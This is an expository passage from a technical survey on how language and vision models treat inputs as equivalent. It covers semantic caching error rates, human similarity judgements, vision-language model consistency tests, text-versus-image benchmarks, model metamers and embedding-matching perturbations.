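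None of these figures comes from a cache that was serving live users, though replayed logs at least contain questions people actually asked. Gill and colleagues also collected statistics from 20 regular ChatGPT users, who had made about 27,000 queries in total. On average, 31% of a person's queries closely resembled one of their own earlier queries. This suggests how often a personal cache might find a match, but not how often the match would be valid. Evidence from companies is even scarcer. *Verified Semantic Prompt Caching*, a set of slides by Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, has a heading that calls existing semantic caches unreliable and not deployable in production, and under it quotes a researcher at an international car-sharing platform that had wanted to use one.

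Thresholds are hard to compare because unrelated prompts score differently in different embedding models. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found that random pairs of queries had an average similarity of about 0 with MiniLM but between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base. The study's MiniLM threshold of 0.55 would make nearly every pair a hit with gte-base, so the study used 0.85 for gte-base instead. Each threshold was the median similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour in that model. This makes the two caches reuse answers at roughly the same rate but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't show that the answers are valid.

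*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) proposes comparing caches more fairly by plotting precision against hit rate (the share of queries answered from the cache) as the threshold varies. An operator can then compare two caches at the same hit rate, even if their thresholds differ. Each row of the table above gives only one point on such a curve.

### Why a better threshold may not exist

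A threshold can fail even if an operator tunes it perfectly. Suppose that q⁺ is a prompt for which the answer stored under prompt k is valid, q⁻ is one for which it is invalid, and

cos(k, q⁻) ≥ cos(k, q⁺)

As Zhang and colleagues point out, every threshold low enough to accept q⁺ then also accepts q⁻.

Adding a constraint to a question can change the required answer but hardly move the embedding, so the new question can easily score closer to the original than a paraphrase does. Suppose the cache holds an answer to "How much paracetamol may an adult take in a day?" The question "How much paracetamol may an adult who weighs 45 kg take in a day?" repeats every word, but the safe limit may be lower for someone that light. "What's the daily limit on acetaminophen for grown-ups?" shares no words with the stored question but has the same answer. If the 45 kg question has a similarity of 0.95 to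 the stored one and the acetaminophen question 0.88, a threshold of 0.9 gets both wrong. Lowering it to 0.85 still wrongly accepts the 45 kg question, and raising it to 0.97 still wrongly rejects the acetaminophen question.

Among real search queries, some correct matches also have lower similarity scores than some wrong ones. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, replayed queries from a web search log. "Best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight" had a similarity of 0.890, and a human reviewer accepted the match. A cache with a threshold of 0.97 would reject that pair, yet it still gave wrong answers to more than 1% of all queries in the log.

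Some of this overlap arises because a single threshold applies to every stored prompt. If valid matches for one stored prompt start at 0.85 and invalid matches for another reach 0.95, giving each prompt its own threshold solves the problem. In the paracetamol example, however, both new questions are matched against the same stored prompt, so a separate threshold doesn't help. A cache that has only the similarity score can at best estimate the risk of reusing the answer and sometimes run the model instead.

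### vCache: a rule for each stored prompt

The system vCache, which Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2026) present in *vCache*, works this way. The operator sets a limit δ on the error rate, say 1%, and the cache learns a separate rule for each stored prompt. It fits an S-shaped curve to the chance that a hit with similarity s is valid:

P(valid | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − θ)))

Here θ is the similarity at which the chance is one half, and γ sets how steeply the chance rises. The data for the curve come from cache misses. Whenever the language model answers a new prompt, the system compares the new answer with the one stored for the most similar prompt and records whether reusing the stored answer would have been correct.

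A few such labels can't determine the curve precisely, so vCache uses a pessimistic estimate α of the chance that the hit is valid. It reuses the stored answer with probability δ / (1 − α), or always if this exceeds 1. For example, if α is 0.95 and δ is 1%, it reuses the answer 20% of the time, so the chance of a wrong answer from the cache is at most 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The other 80% of the time, the language model generates a new answer, which also provides another label.

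Each query is guaranteed to have a probability of at most δ of getting a wrong stored answer, but only if the curve has the right shape and the queries are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. The paracetamol example violates the assumption about shape, because the curve can only rise as similarity increases, yet a hit at 0.88 is valid and a hit at 0.95 is invalid.

Schroeder and colleagues report that vCache kept within its limits in their tests, with up to 12.5 times the hit rate and up to 26 times lower error rates than the systems they compared it with. Cui and colleagues ran it again on three sets of prompts from the benchmarks that came with it. With δ at 1%, their results imply the following:

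| Prompts | Hits, share of all queries | Wrong answers, share of all queries | Wrong answers, share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts and paraphrases | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Classification prompts | 17.4% | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 0.41% | 11.8% |

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all queries, including the many that the language model answers. In the web searches, vCache's error rate was less than half its limit, but about one in eight of the stored answers it returned was wrong. Anyone using cache hits as evidence that prompts are equivalent needs the error rate among stored answers (last column), which this kind of limit doesn't control.

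### What counts as a wrong answer

The labels also determine what vCache guarantees. If the system records a stored answer as correct whenever it matches the language model's new answer, the guarantee limits how often cached answers differ from the model's, not how often they are wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a re-implementation of vCache on a task where the model was right only 8–38% of the time. It found that 62–92% of cache hits were wrong according to the reference answers, which matched the model's own error rate.

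A cache hit labeled correct may show only that two prompts produce the same output. In the classification prompts, a stored answer counts as correct if it is the same string as the model's answer, so a hit between prompts about reviews of two different films can be labeled correct because both get the answer "positive". Reusing the answer is harmless, but a researcher who treated such hits as paraphrases would falsely merge prompts with different meanings.

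The benchmark's labels for web searches come from classes of equivalent queries. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, approved pairs as equivalent, and a program then grouped them by connected components, so one wrong approval can join two large classes. That may be one reason why Cui and colleagues found these labels looser than their human reviewers. On a set of chat prompts, replacing one language-model judge with a stricter one cut the hits to between 44% and 62% of their previous number. The two systems in that test, vCache and Cui and colleagues' own, stayed within the limit under both judges, although the judges disagreed about which answers were wrong.

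Another approach is to keep vCache's rule but improve the similarity score. *MVR-cache* (2026) splits each prompt into segments and embeds each one separately, which could help a constraint such as "weighs 45 kg" stand out. The paper reports more hits than vCache at the same limit. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the gain was small for web searches, where hits rose from 3.01% to 3.17% of queries with δ at 1%.

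### Krites: judging borderline pairs in the background

A language model can read both prompts in full and detect a constraint that hardly affects the embedding. But checking each match before the user gets an answer loses much of the time the cache saves. In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, Singh, Wang and colleagues at Apple (2026) describe Krites, which runs the check after the user has an answer.

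Krites is designed for a cache with two parts. One holds answers to common questions that people or a larger model have vetted in advance, and the other stores the language model's answers to users' questions as they come in. For example, the vetted part might hold an answer to "Can my dog have honey?" when a user asks "What's the word on my dog having honey?" If the similarity falls just below the threshold, this user gets an answer from the second part or from the language model. Meanwhile, a judge compares the two prompts, checking names, places, times and quantities, and whether the answer needs to be current or personal. If the judge approves the match, Krites also stores the vetted answer under the new wording, so the next person who uses that wording, or one close to it, gets the vetted answer.

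Singh and colleagues simulated this with two of the vCache benchmarks. The share of queries that got a vetted answer rose from 8.2% to 19.4% for chat prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for searches. The total number of hits stayed the same, so answers improved but the model ran just as often. The simulation used the benchmarks' own labels as the judge, so the judge never made a mistake by the benchmarks' standard. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human verdicts on 99 of 100 borderline pairs.

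Singh and colleagues calculate that the error added by a real judge's mistakes is at most the judge's false-approval rate times the share of traffic answered from approved entries. With a false-approval rate of 2% and a share of 30%, the added error is at most 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6% of queries.

This works only if 2% of the answers from approved entries are wrong. That share can be much higher than the share of bad pairs that the judge approves. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 pairs, of which 50 match, and it approves all 50 and 2% of the other 950. It then approves 69 pairs, 19 of which are wrong. If all approved entries are equally popular, 28% of the answers from them are wrong, and the added error is about 8% of queries. Krites could easily face such a mix, since the simulation sent the judge every prompt that missed the vetted part, however low its similarity. The 99 out of 100 figure doesn't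 show what share of approvals are wrong, because it combines wrong approvals with wrong rejections.

The judge also doesn't check matches above the threshold, so it can't correct a threshold that is too low. Krites exceeded the error limit in 9 of 15 combinations of prompt set and limit when Cui and colleagues tested it with the benchmark labels as its judge.

### Unspent error budgets

Cui and colleagues treat the limit δ as an allowance for wrong answers. On the three sets of prompts in random order, vCache used only 12–55% of it. A cache with the right threshold for each stored prompt, chosen afterwards with all the labels known, could have had at least four times as many hits as vCache within the same allowance.

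One cause is a shortage of labels. vCache never reuses an answer until it has at least four labels for the stored prompt, and between 33% and 64% of its decisions involved prompts with fewer. The other cause is that vCache applies its error limit, δ, to each query separately. Suppose half of all queries have no usable match, 30% have a match with a 0.2% risk of error, and 20% have a match with a 3% risk. With δ at 1%, vCache would reuse answers for the whole 30% but for only a third of the 20%, even if it knew the risks exactly. This would give hits on 37% of queries and wrong answers on 0.26%. A rule that limits only the overall error rate to 1% could reuse every match, giving hits on 50% of queries and wrong answers on 0.66%. However, some users would then face a 3% risk, which vCache's stricter guarantee rules out.

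The paper's own system, Surplus, limits the overall error rate. It shares labels among paraphrases of the same question, ranks new queries by estimated risk, and reuses answers for the safest ones until the estimated error approaches the limit. On the randomly ordered prompts, it had 40% more cache hits than vCache.

### When the prompts change

A threshold that works today may fail when users start asking about something else. To test this, Cui and colleagues sorted 45,000 classification prompts so that they arrived one class at a time. One cache used conformal risk control, a standard statistical method, to set its threshold on the first 10% of the prompts, then kept it fixed. The method's guarantee assumes that the order of the prompts doesn't matter. With an error budget of 1%, this cache's final error was 11.4% to 12.5% of all queries. vCache, which keeps learning, stayed within error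 budgets of 0.5% and 1% but exceeded the 2% budget by up to 43%.

Calibration can also fail when the prompts arrive in random order. For each of nine combinations of prompts and budget, the researchers chose a fixed threshold on a fifth of the data, or the strictest available if none passed. On the rest of the data, that threshold exceeded the budget in at least one run of every combination. This is probably because the cache keeps growing, and with more stored prompts, a new one is more likely to have a close neighbour that means something different.

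Surplus guards against both problems with random audits. It sends 20% of the prompts that would have been hits to the language model and counts how often the stored answer would have been wrong. Four prompts get a stored answer for every one audited, so Surplus estimates that about four errors reached users for each error found in the audit. This estimate is correct on average for any order of prompts, as long as the audits are random. If the estimated errors exceed the budget, Surplus reuses fewer answers.

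Its error rate stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations, reaching at most 84% of it. This is encouraging, but it comes from replayed benchmarks, and an estimate that is correct on average can still be too low in a particular week. The audits also rely on the same labels as everything else, so if the judge wrongly labels a question about a daily dose of paracetamol and one about a single dose as having the same answer, the audit will count that hit as correct.

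## Deciding when two images show the same thing

A judge can compare two prompts part by part, checking that they name the same drug, quantity and time limit, but images have no agreed parts of this kind. We also can't ask whether one photograph follows from another, as we usually can with sentences, because a photograph makes no particular claim. Many statements are true of a photograph of a dog on a lawn, about the dog's breed, the direction it faces or the length of the grass, and a second photograph of the same dog will fit only some of them. An encoder can't settle which statements matter. A short embedding has to lose some differences between images, and the encoder's training determines which ones.

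As with the mirrored road sign, whether a change preserves the content depends on the question. Cropping a street scene to its centre may leave enough to tell whether there is a bus, but not to count the people waiting if some of them stood at the edge. Rotating the scene a quarter turn changes which way the bus points, and redrawing it in pencil can remove the bus's colour.

### Distances learned from human comparisons

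People find it hard to give pairs of images consistent similarity scores, so researchers usually ask for comparisons. In a two-alternative forced choice test, a person sees a reference image and two variations of it, and picks the one more like the reference. In a second kind of test, the person sees the reference with one variation and says whether they are the same or different. *LipSim* (2023) describes both tests, which supplied the data for two widely used measures, LPIPS (2018) and DreamSim (2023). LPIPS compares the activations of an image network and weights them to match people's judgements of low-level distortions such as blur. DreamSim was trained on generated images that differ in more noticeable ways. Its dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets of a reference and two variations, according to *DiffSim* (2024).

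A forced choice shows which image is closer to the reference, but not whether either image shows the same thing as the reference. Someone who has to match a dog with either a cat or a lorry will choose the cat. People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any measure can match their choices. If four out of five people choose the left image, a measure can match at most 80% of the votes.

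*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared the measures without collecting new votes, by assuming that people see two crops of one texture as more alike than a crop and a computer-generated imitation. Across 10,000 random pairings for each way of generating imitations, DreamSim assigned the smallest distance to the two genuine crops more consistently than LPIPS or a third measure, DISTS. This supports using DreamSim to judge whether two images show the same texture, even if they show different bricks.

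However, a single distance can't reflect the respect in which people are asked to compare two images. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) compare a picture of a cow statue with four others that resemble it in colour, pose, ground surface or pattern, so none of the four is simply the most similar. They showed people three generated images at a time and asked which was the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting or background. Five people judged each combination of images and respect, and the researchers dropped a combination if three or more couldn't tell. They ended up with about one million votes on 24,342 triplets.

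To learn from these votes, a model gives each pair in the triplet a similarity, and the most similar pair implies that the third image is the odd one out. If s₁₂ is the similarity of images 1 and 2, the predicted chance that people pick image 3 is

p₃ = e^(s₁₂/τ) / (e^(s₁₂/τ) + e^(s₁₃/τ) + e^(s₂₃/τ))

where τ sets how sharply the prediction responds to differences. With similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the chance is 94%. It is still 94% if we subtract 0.4 from all three similarities. The votes can therefore teach a model which pairs are more alike, but they don't fix the similarity at which two images count as the same. The same-or-different test could supply that cut-off.

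Wang and colleagues found that even the strongest vision-language models they tested (models that take images and text and reply in text) often disagreed with the human consensus about how similar images were in a named respect. A model they trained on people's votes came closer to that consensus. It also did better than the other methods on images from 17 image-processing and image-generation systems that had supplied none of its training images.

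*AppCon-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell that two images match in one respect, the material an object is made of. The model has to match a reference image to a candidate with the same material when the shape or the lighting has changed. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 77.0%, 74.5% and 59.5% of the time on three versions of the task, and on each version it was more accurate when the shape changed than when the lighting did. A somewhat weaker model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was right 72.2% of the time on the first version, but its agreement with people was only 0.39 (kappa). Accuracy and agreement can differ because people misjudge materials too, so a measure meant to predict when people see two images as the same would have to be wrong in the same cases as people are.

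Studies also differ in what they count as agreement. If a measure scores every image exactly two points higher than a person does, its scores correlate perfectly with that person's. *CLPIPS* (2026) uses a stricter statistic, the intraclass correlation coefficient, which also penalises this constant difference. It concludes that similarity measures still do not fully match human judgements specific to a user or task.

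### Pairs that CLIP merges and DINOv2 separates

A second method, which needs no ratings at the start, looks for pairs of images on which two encoders disagree. One encoder, CLIP, learns from captioned images. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers the image's similarity to other captions. The caption "A dog on the grass" fits a dog facing either way, so it does little to train CLIP to record the direction. The other encoder, DINOv2, learns from images alone, partly by learning to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. It tends to keep more visual detail.

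Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched the image collections ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They inspected the pairs by eye to find the detail that CLIP had missed, then wrote a question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing between two options would succeed on 25% of pairs.

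People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so they got between 91% and 96% of the pairs right, depending on how their errors were spread across the pairs. GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points lower. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, which is chance level. We should expect this from a model that can't tell the images apart, because it gives both the same answer and so gets every pair wrong. Low scores on this test are therefore direct evidence of false merges.

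CLIP itself causes some of these failures. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP to read images, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7 across the nine kinds tested. When Tong and colleagues replaced part of the CLIP input to a LLaVA model with input from DINOv2, the model scored higher on the visual questions but became worse at following instructions.

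They also tested whether larger versions of CLIP solve the problem, using the simpler task of matching two images to two descriptions. The average scores of ten models ranged from 19.3% to 39.3%. The largest model, with about 5 billion parameters, scored 33.3%, while the best had fewer than 1 billion. Tong and colleagues conclude that scale helps with only two of the nine kinds of detail, colour and the state of an object. However, *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the scores for individual kinds, because each kind has only 15 pairs and one pair moves a score by 6.67 points. Different training can help. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) raised one CLIP model's average from 18.5% to 30.4% by training it further on image-editing data and long captions.

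Scores on the main benchmark, MMVP, have risen since 2024. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare several training methods for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and list accuracies from 51.5% to 69.4%. If these are shares of pairs, the small model now does far better than GPT-4V did. If they are shares of questions, 69.4% could correspond to as few as 39% of pairs, because each wrong answer can make a different pair count as wrong. Either way, the scores are still well below people's, and they are little evidence of how well the largest current models do.

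Disagreement between encoders is a good way to find candidate pairs, but it doesn't establish whether two images are equivalent. DINOv2 may give a low similarity to two photographs of the same dog because the background has changed, while CLIP's high similarity would be correct for many questions. Tong and colleagues therefore had to inspect the pairs and write the questions by hand. The search also misses differences that neither encoder captures, so a collection with no CLIP-blind pairs could still contain many pairs that both encoders score as similar but people would consider different.

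### Changes that should leave the content alone

Researchers can also create a pair by altering one image in a way that should not matter. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each image. They shifted it sideways by up to 16 pixels, moving the pixels that left one edge to the other, and cropped or padded it by up to 16 pixels. They also shrank it to 90% of its size, rotated it by 30 degrees, and printed short texts such as "Answer 'No'" near the middle.

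In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to the question "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" after a barely visible shift of two pixels. For each kind of alteration, the table gives the share of questions whose answer changed at least once. The images come from NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about natural photographs. The last two models were tested on only the first 560 images.

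| Model | Shift | Crop or pad | Rotation | Printed text | Any of the 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 17% | 17% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24% | 21% | 30% | 28% | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11% | 11% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 18% | 15% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 17% | 16% | 41% | 49% |

The last column depends on how many alterations the researchers try. A single alteration changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer 7% of the time. If those changes had been spread randomly across the questions, 27 alterations would have changed the answer at least once for 86% of the questions. The actual figure is 36%, so the changes are concentrated in certain questions, where about five of the 27 alterations lead to a different answer. A researcher who tried only one alteration per image would miss most of these questions.

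GPT-4o's 93% comes almost entirely from the printed text, which Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the least harmless of their alterations. The text doesn't hide the butterflies, but a model might reasonably read it. On another benchmark, printed text changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to 58% of the questions about text in the image, compared with 12–18% for other kinds of question. Adding a line of text to an image may change the right answer to a question like "What does the sign say?" The sideways shifts are stronger evidence of a fault, because it is hard to think of an ordinary question whose right answer they would change.

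Rotation needs more care because it can change the correct answer to a question about an image. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out the questions whose answers depend on orientation, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" They then rotated each image in steps of 30 degrees. Answers changed much more often for these questions, as they should, but they also changed for many of the others. Without the sorting, the researchers would have counted correct changes as errors. A person should check the sorting, because it is a judgement about meaning.

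In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested changes that should leave the answer the same and changes that should alter it. They ran 22 models on seven datasets, six of which place two pictures side by side and ask a question such as "Which animal has longer fur?", with the options "left" and "right". Swapping the pictures, or replacing the correct one with a picture that makes the other side correct, changes the right answer without changing the question.

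They score consistency as the share of cases in which the model's answer stayed the same when it should have, or changed when it should have. To compare datasets with different numbers of options, they correct for guessing in the same way as kappa corrects for chance agreement, so guessing scores 0 and perfect consistency scores 1. With two options, a raw consistency of 90% becomes 0.8. The averages over all models were:

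| Change | Should the answer change? | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the image | No | 0.79 |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | No | 0.67 |
| Brighten the image | No | 0.63 |
| Turn the question into an instruction | No | 0.78 |
| Make the question wordier | No | 0.63 |
| Swap the two pictures | Yes | 0.46 |
| Replace the correct picture | Yes | 0.00 |
| Add "not" to the question | Yes | 0.35 |
| Use the opposite word ("shorter" for "longer") | Yes | 0.09 |

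When the researchers replaced the correct picture, the models changed their answers only half the time, no more often than by chance. A study that used only the first five changes would have made the models look much better. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best, InternVL2-40B, averaged 0.71 over all the changes.

A rotation preserves the answer here only if each picture turns in its own place. If the whole image turned by 90 degrees, one animal would end up above the other, and neither "left" nor "right" would make sense.

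*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard for preserved content. It treats an image as equivalent to versions in a mosaic or greyscale style, and to versions with part of an object hidden. You can still count the cars in a greyscale image, but you can't tell which one is red. Hiding part of an object removes evidence, so a careful person might give different answers to two versions with different parts hidden.

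Their method adjusts a model's parameters for each test question until its answers to the different versions agree. On restyled images, this raised Qwen2-VL's consistency from 62% to 99% but its accuracy only from 21% to 23%, so its consistent answers were usually wrong.

### The same content as text and as image

In some fields, standard software can convert a text into an image that carries the same information, so no one has to judge whether the two match. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) does this in four fields. A chess position can be a line of characters in Forsyth–Edwards notation or a picture of the board. A molecule can be a string called SMILES or a diagram, and a melody can be letters in ABC notation or sheet music. A mathematical graph, meaning points joined by lines, can be a table of zeros and ones or a drawing. The benchmark has 3,200 multiple-choice questions with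 four options, and each model answers them once from the text and once from the image.

If a model is right with probability p on text and q on images, and the two answers are otherwise unrelated, they will match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3

The second term covers cases where the model happens to pick the same wrong option out of three. Tang and colleagues use a similar baseline with equal accuracies. The last column below gives the formula's result for the accuracies in the table.

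| Model | Right on text | Right on images | Same answer to both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 65% | 63% | 54% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 83% | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55% | 48% | 45% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 35% | 35% | 26% |

The answers matched only about 7 to 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict, and part of that excess is probably because some questions are easy in both forms. So if one of these models gives the same answer to a board and its notation, that is weak evidence that it represents them alike. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

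The gap between models' scores on text and on images varies greatly by field. GPT-5 did slightly better on pictures of chessboards (75%) than on chess notation (71%), but its score on music fell from 81% with letters to 34% with sheet music. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 97% on graphs given as tables of connections, but 39% on drawings of the same graphs. A drawing contains the same connections as the table, but they may be harder to extract. Tang and colleagues found that models invented connections when the boundary between two image patches fell near a point where lines cross.

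Text can also cause problems, because a language model may read "PP", two neighbouring pawns, as one token. But when Tang and colleagues forced Qwen2.5-VL-72B to read each piece separately, its accuracy on chess hardly changed (54.2% before, 54.0% after). They suggest that the benefit of clearer tokens and the harm of unfamiliar ones cancelled out.

Equivalence by construction also has small gaps. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that chess notation records castling rights and the possibility of capturing en passant, which a picture of the board doesn't always reveal. A player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook has moved, so two games can reach positions that look identical even though castling is allowed in only one. Only the notation distinguishes these positions. This makes no difference to the question "Who has more pawns?", but treating the positions as the same is a false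 merge when the question is "Is castling legal here?" According to Tang and colleagues, such differences affect performance in only a very small minority of cases.

They also changed the resolution of the images, removed the colour and turned them upside down. Accuracy changed by at most 3.1%, and they take this as a sign that the models respond to the content and not to superficial features. But average accuracy is an insensitive test of this, because it stays the same if an alteration corrects as many answers as it spoils. On sheet music, most models' accuracy also had little room to fall, since it was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

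In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on the outputs of models that can both understand and generate images. They asked each model 2,164 questions from existing text benchmarks and had it answer once in ordinary text and once by drawing an image with the answer written in it. As a control, they gave the model the correct answer and asked it only to draw the words. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, graded the results.

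| Model | Text answer | Answer drawn as an image | Given words drawn as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniLIP | 84.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| BAGEL | 77.0 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| Emu3 | 46.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-Image (generates images only) | not tested | 6.5 | 48.4 |

The scores measure correctness out of 100. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to carry meaning from text to images, and that poor drawing doesn't explain the failure. They point out that the scores in the last two columns are nearly uncorrelated across questions. But when almost every score is close to zero, there is too little variation for a correlation to show up. The best of the seven unified models scored only 11.3 when it had to copy words into a picture, so the test can't show whether such a model would draw the right answer if it could write legibly. Qwen-Image's results are more informative, because it drew given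 words far better than it drew answers. But it may not have known the answers, and the study has no text score for it that would let us check.

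## Inputs built to look the same to a model

The tests described so far mostly start with inputs that people consider equivalent and check whether a model treats them alike. Researchers can also start with one input, search for others that give the model nearly the same activations or answers, and ask people whether these inputs mean the same thing. If people say no, the model has made a false merge, possibly one that nobody would have thought to test for.

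### Model metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart. For example, a screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, which affects the eye in the same way as pure yellow light. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI models. A model metamer is an input built to produce nearly the same activations as a reference input at a chosen layer.

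To make one, they record the activations a of a natural image or sound at the chosen layer. They then start from white noise and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the input in the direction that most reduces the mismatch

‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

where a′ stands for the activations of the changed input. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

A layer that adds two numbers, f(x, y) = x + y, shows what this search does. The reference input (3, 1) has an activation of 4. Suppose the search starts from the noise (5, −3), which has an activation of 2. Both numbers affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and stops at (6, −2). The activation now matches the reference, but the two numbers still differ by 8, compared with 2 in the reference. The search corrects only what affects the layer's output and leaves the rest of the noise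 in place. Real networks are more complicated, but this is one reason their metamers can look noisy.

If two inputs match exactly at one layer, they also match at every later layer, so the set of metamers can grow with depth but never shrink. The search finds only approximate matches, so Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the reference's much more closely than random pairs of natural inputs match each other, and if the model gave the metamer and the reference the same label.

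People had to name the object or word in each metamer. They weren't asked whether it looked or sounded identical to its reference. Nearly every model would fail that test, because people can notice differences that have nothing to do with the model's task. Naming is a lenient standard for sameness, since photographs of two different dogs would meet it.

### Human recognition layer by layer

For images, Feather and colleagues tested ten models, five trained on the standard ImageNet collection and five on larger collections. Groups of 22 and 21 people assigned each image to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers tended to look much like the original, and people could usually recognise them. For all ten models, people became less accurate as the layers got deeper and were close to chance at the last layers, although the models still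 recognised their own metamers as accurately as natural images. Many metamers from late layers look like noise, and people's answers to late-layer metamers showed no reliable pattern, which suggests that the images didn't contain even a distorted hint of the right object.

The result was similar for two models that recognise spoken words. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips and identified the word in the middle from a list of 793. Metamers from late layers sounded like noise, and the listeners did much worse on them.

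Four models trained without labels gave similar results, which suggests that training labels are not the cause. Like DINOv2, these models learn to match different crops of the same image. Their designers chose to train for that invariance, but the models evidently acquire many others. Training on images with altered textures, which makes models rely more on shape, didn't help either.

Adversarial training helped most consistently. It alters the training images slightly, in ways designed to mislead the model, and teaches the model to give the correct label anyway. Every adversarially trained image model had more recognisable metamers than its standard counterpart, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Random changes of the same size didn't help in this way. Robustness alone didn't explain the benefit either. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the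 correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which could be due to chance.

Researchers can also get clearer pictures by making the search favour smooth images. This made one standard model's metamers easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more. Feather and colleagues otherwise avoid the technique because it hides the invariances they want to find. The same caution applies to any picture meant to show what part of a network responds to, since its natural look may come from the search.

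A metamer that looks like noise is a clear false merge, but it doesn't show how common such errors are. Such images are rare among photographs, so a researcher who groups ordinary photographs by their late-layer activations may never find one. Passing the test also shows little. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be near copies of the original.

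### Invariances peculiar to one model

Some of what a model ignores may be irrelevant to recognising objects, in which case other models should learn to ignore it too. To test this, Feather and colleagues showed each model's metamers to the other models. Other models mostly failed to recognise metamers made from the late layers of a standard ResNet50, a widely used image model. When other models recognised a set of metamers well, people usually did too, and the correlation was strong for both images and sounds. Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from invariances that are specific to one model and unnecessary for the task.

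If so, an input built to look the same to several models at once should be easier to recognise, because one model can be sensitive to features that another is not. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this with sets of three or four models in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search improves the image for one model for ten steps, then for the next, cycling through the set. They matched activations at 20%, 50% and 80% of each model's depth.

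The method worked for convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches. At the deepest of the three points, single networks gave unrecognisable metamers, but sets of networks gave recognisable ones. The judges' average accuracy was 0.48 at the early point, 0.55 in the middle and 0.42 at the late one, while late metamers in most earlier experiments had scored below 0.2.

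About 25 other image models produced these scores. Lukas and colleagues used models in place of human viewers, relying on the finding that models and people tend to recognise the same metamers. Their results for vision transformers show the limits of this substitution. Sets of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that closely resembled the original, yet the other models often failed to recognise them. Sets of standard transformers produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Showing how far the improvement extends beyond convolutional networks would require human viewers.

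Another, simpler explanation for the improvement is that each extra model adds conditions the image has to satisfy. If one model computes x + y and another computes x + 2y, the only input that gives the same outputs as (3, 1), which are 4 and 5, is (3, 1) itself. With enough conditions, the search has to rebuild the original image, whether or not the models share any invariances with people. A control experiment could match equally many activations in a single model and check whether recognition improves as much.

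### Matching the embedding of a different image

A metamer search starts from noise, so a metamer may look like nothing in particular. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, start from a photograph instead and try to match the embedding of a second photograph that shows something else. If x is the first image, t the second and f the encoder, they look for a change Δ that reduces

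½ ‖f(x + Δ) − f(t)‖²

Gradient descent took about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size. The experiments mainly used ImageBind, which embeds images, text and other kinds of input in one space and uses a version of CLIP to process images. By eye, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals, and the average change per pixel was very small. Yet ImageBind classified altered pictures of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. Altered pictures of a church, a cauliflower and a strawberry all had nearly the same embedding as a picture of a boy with a fish.

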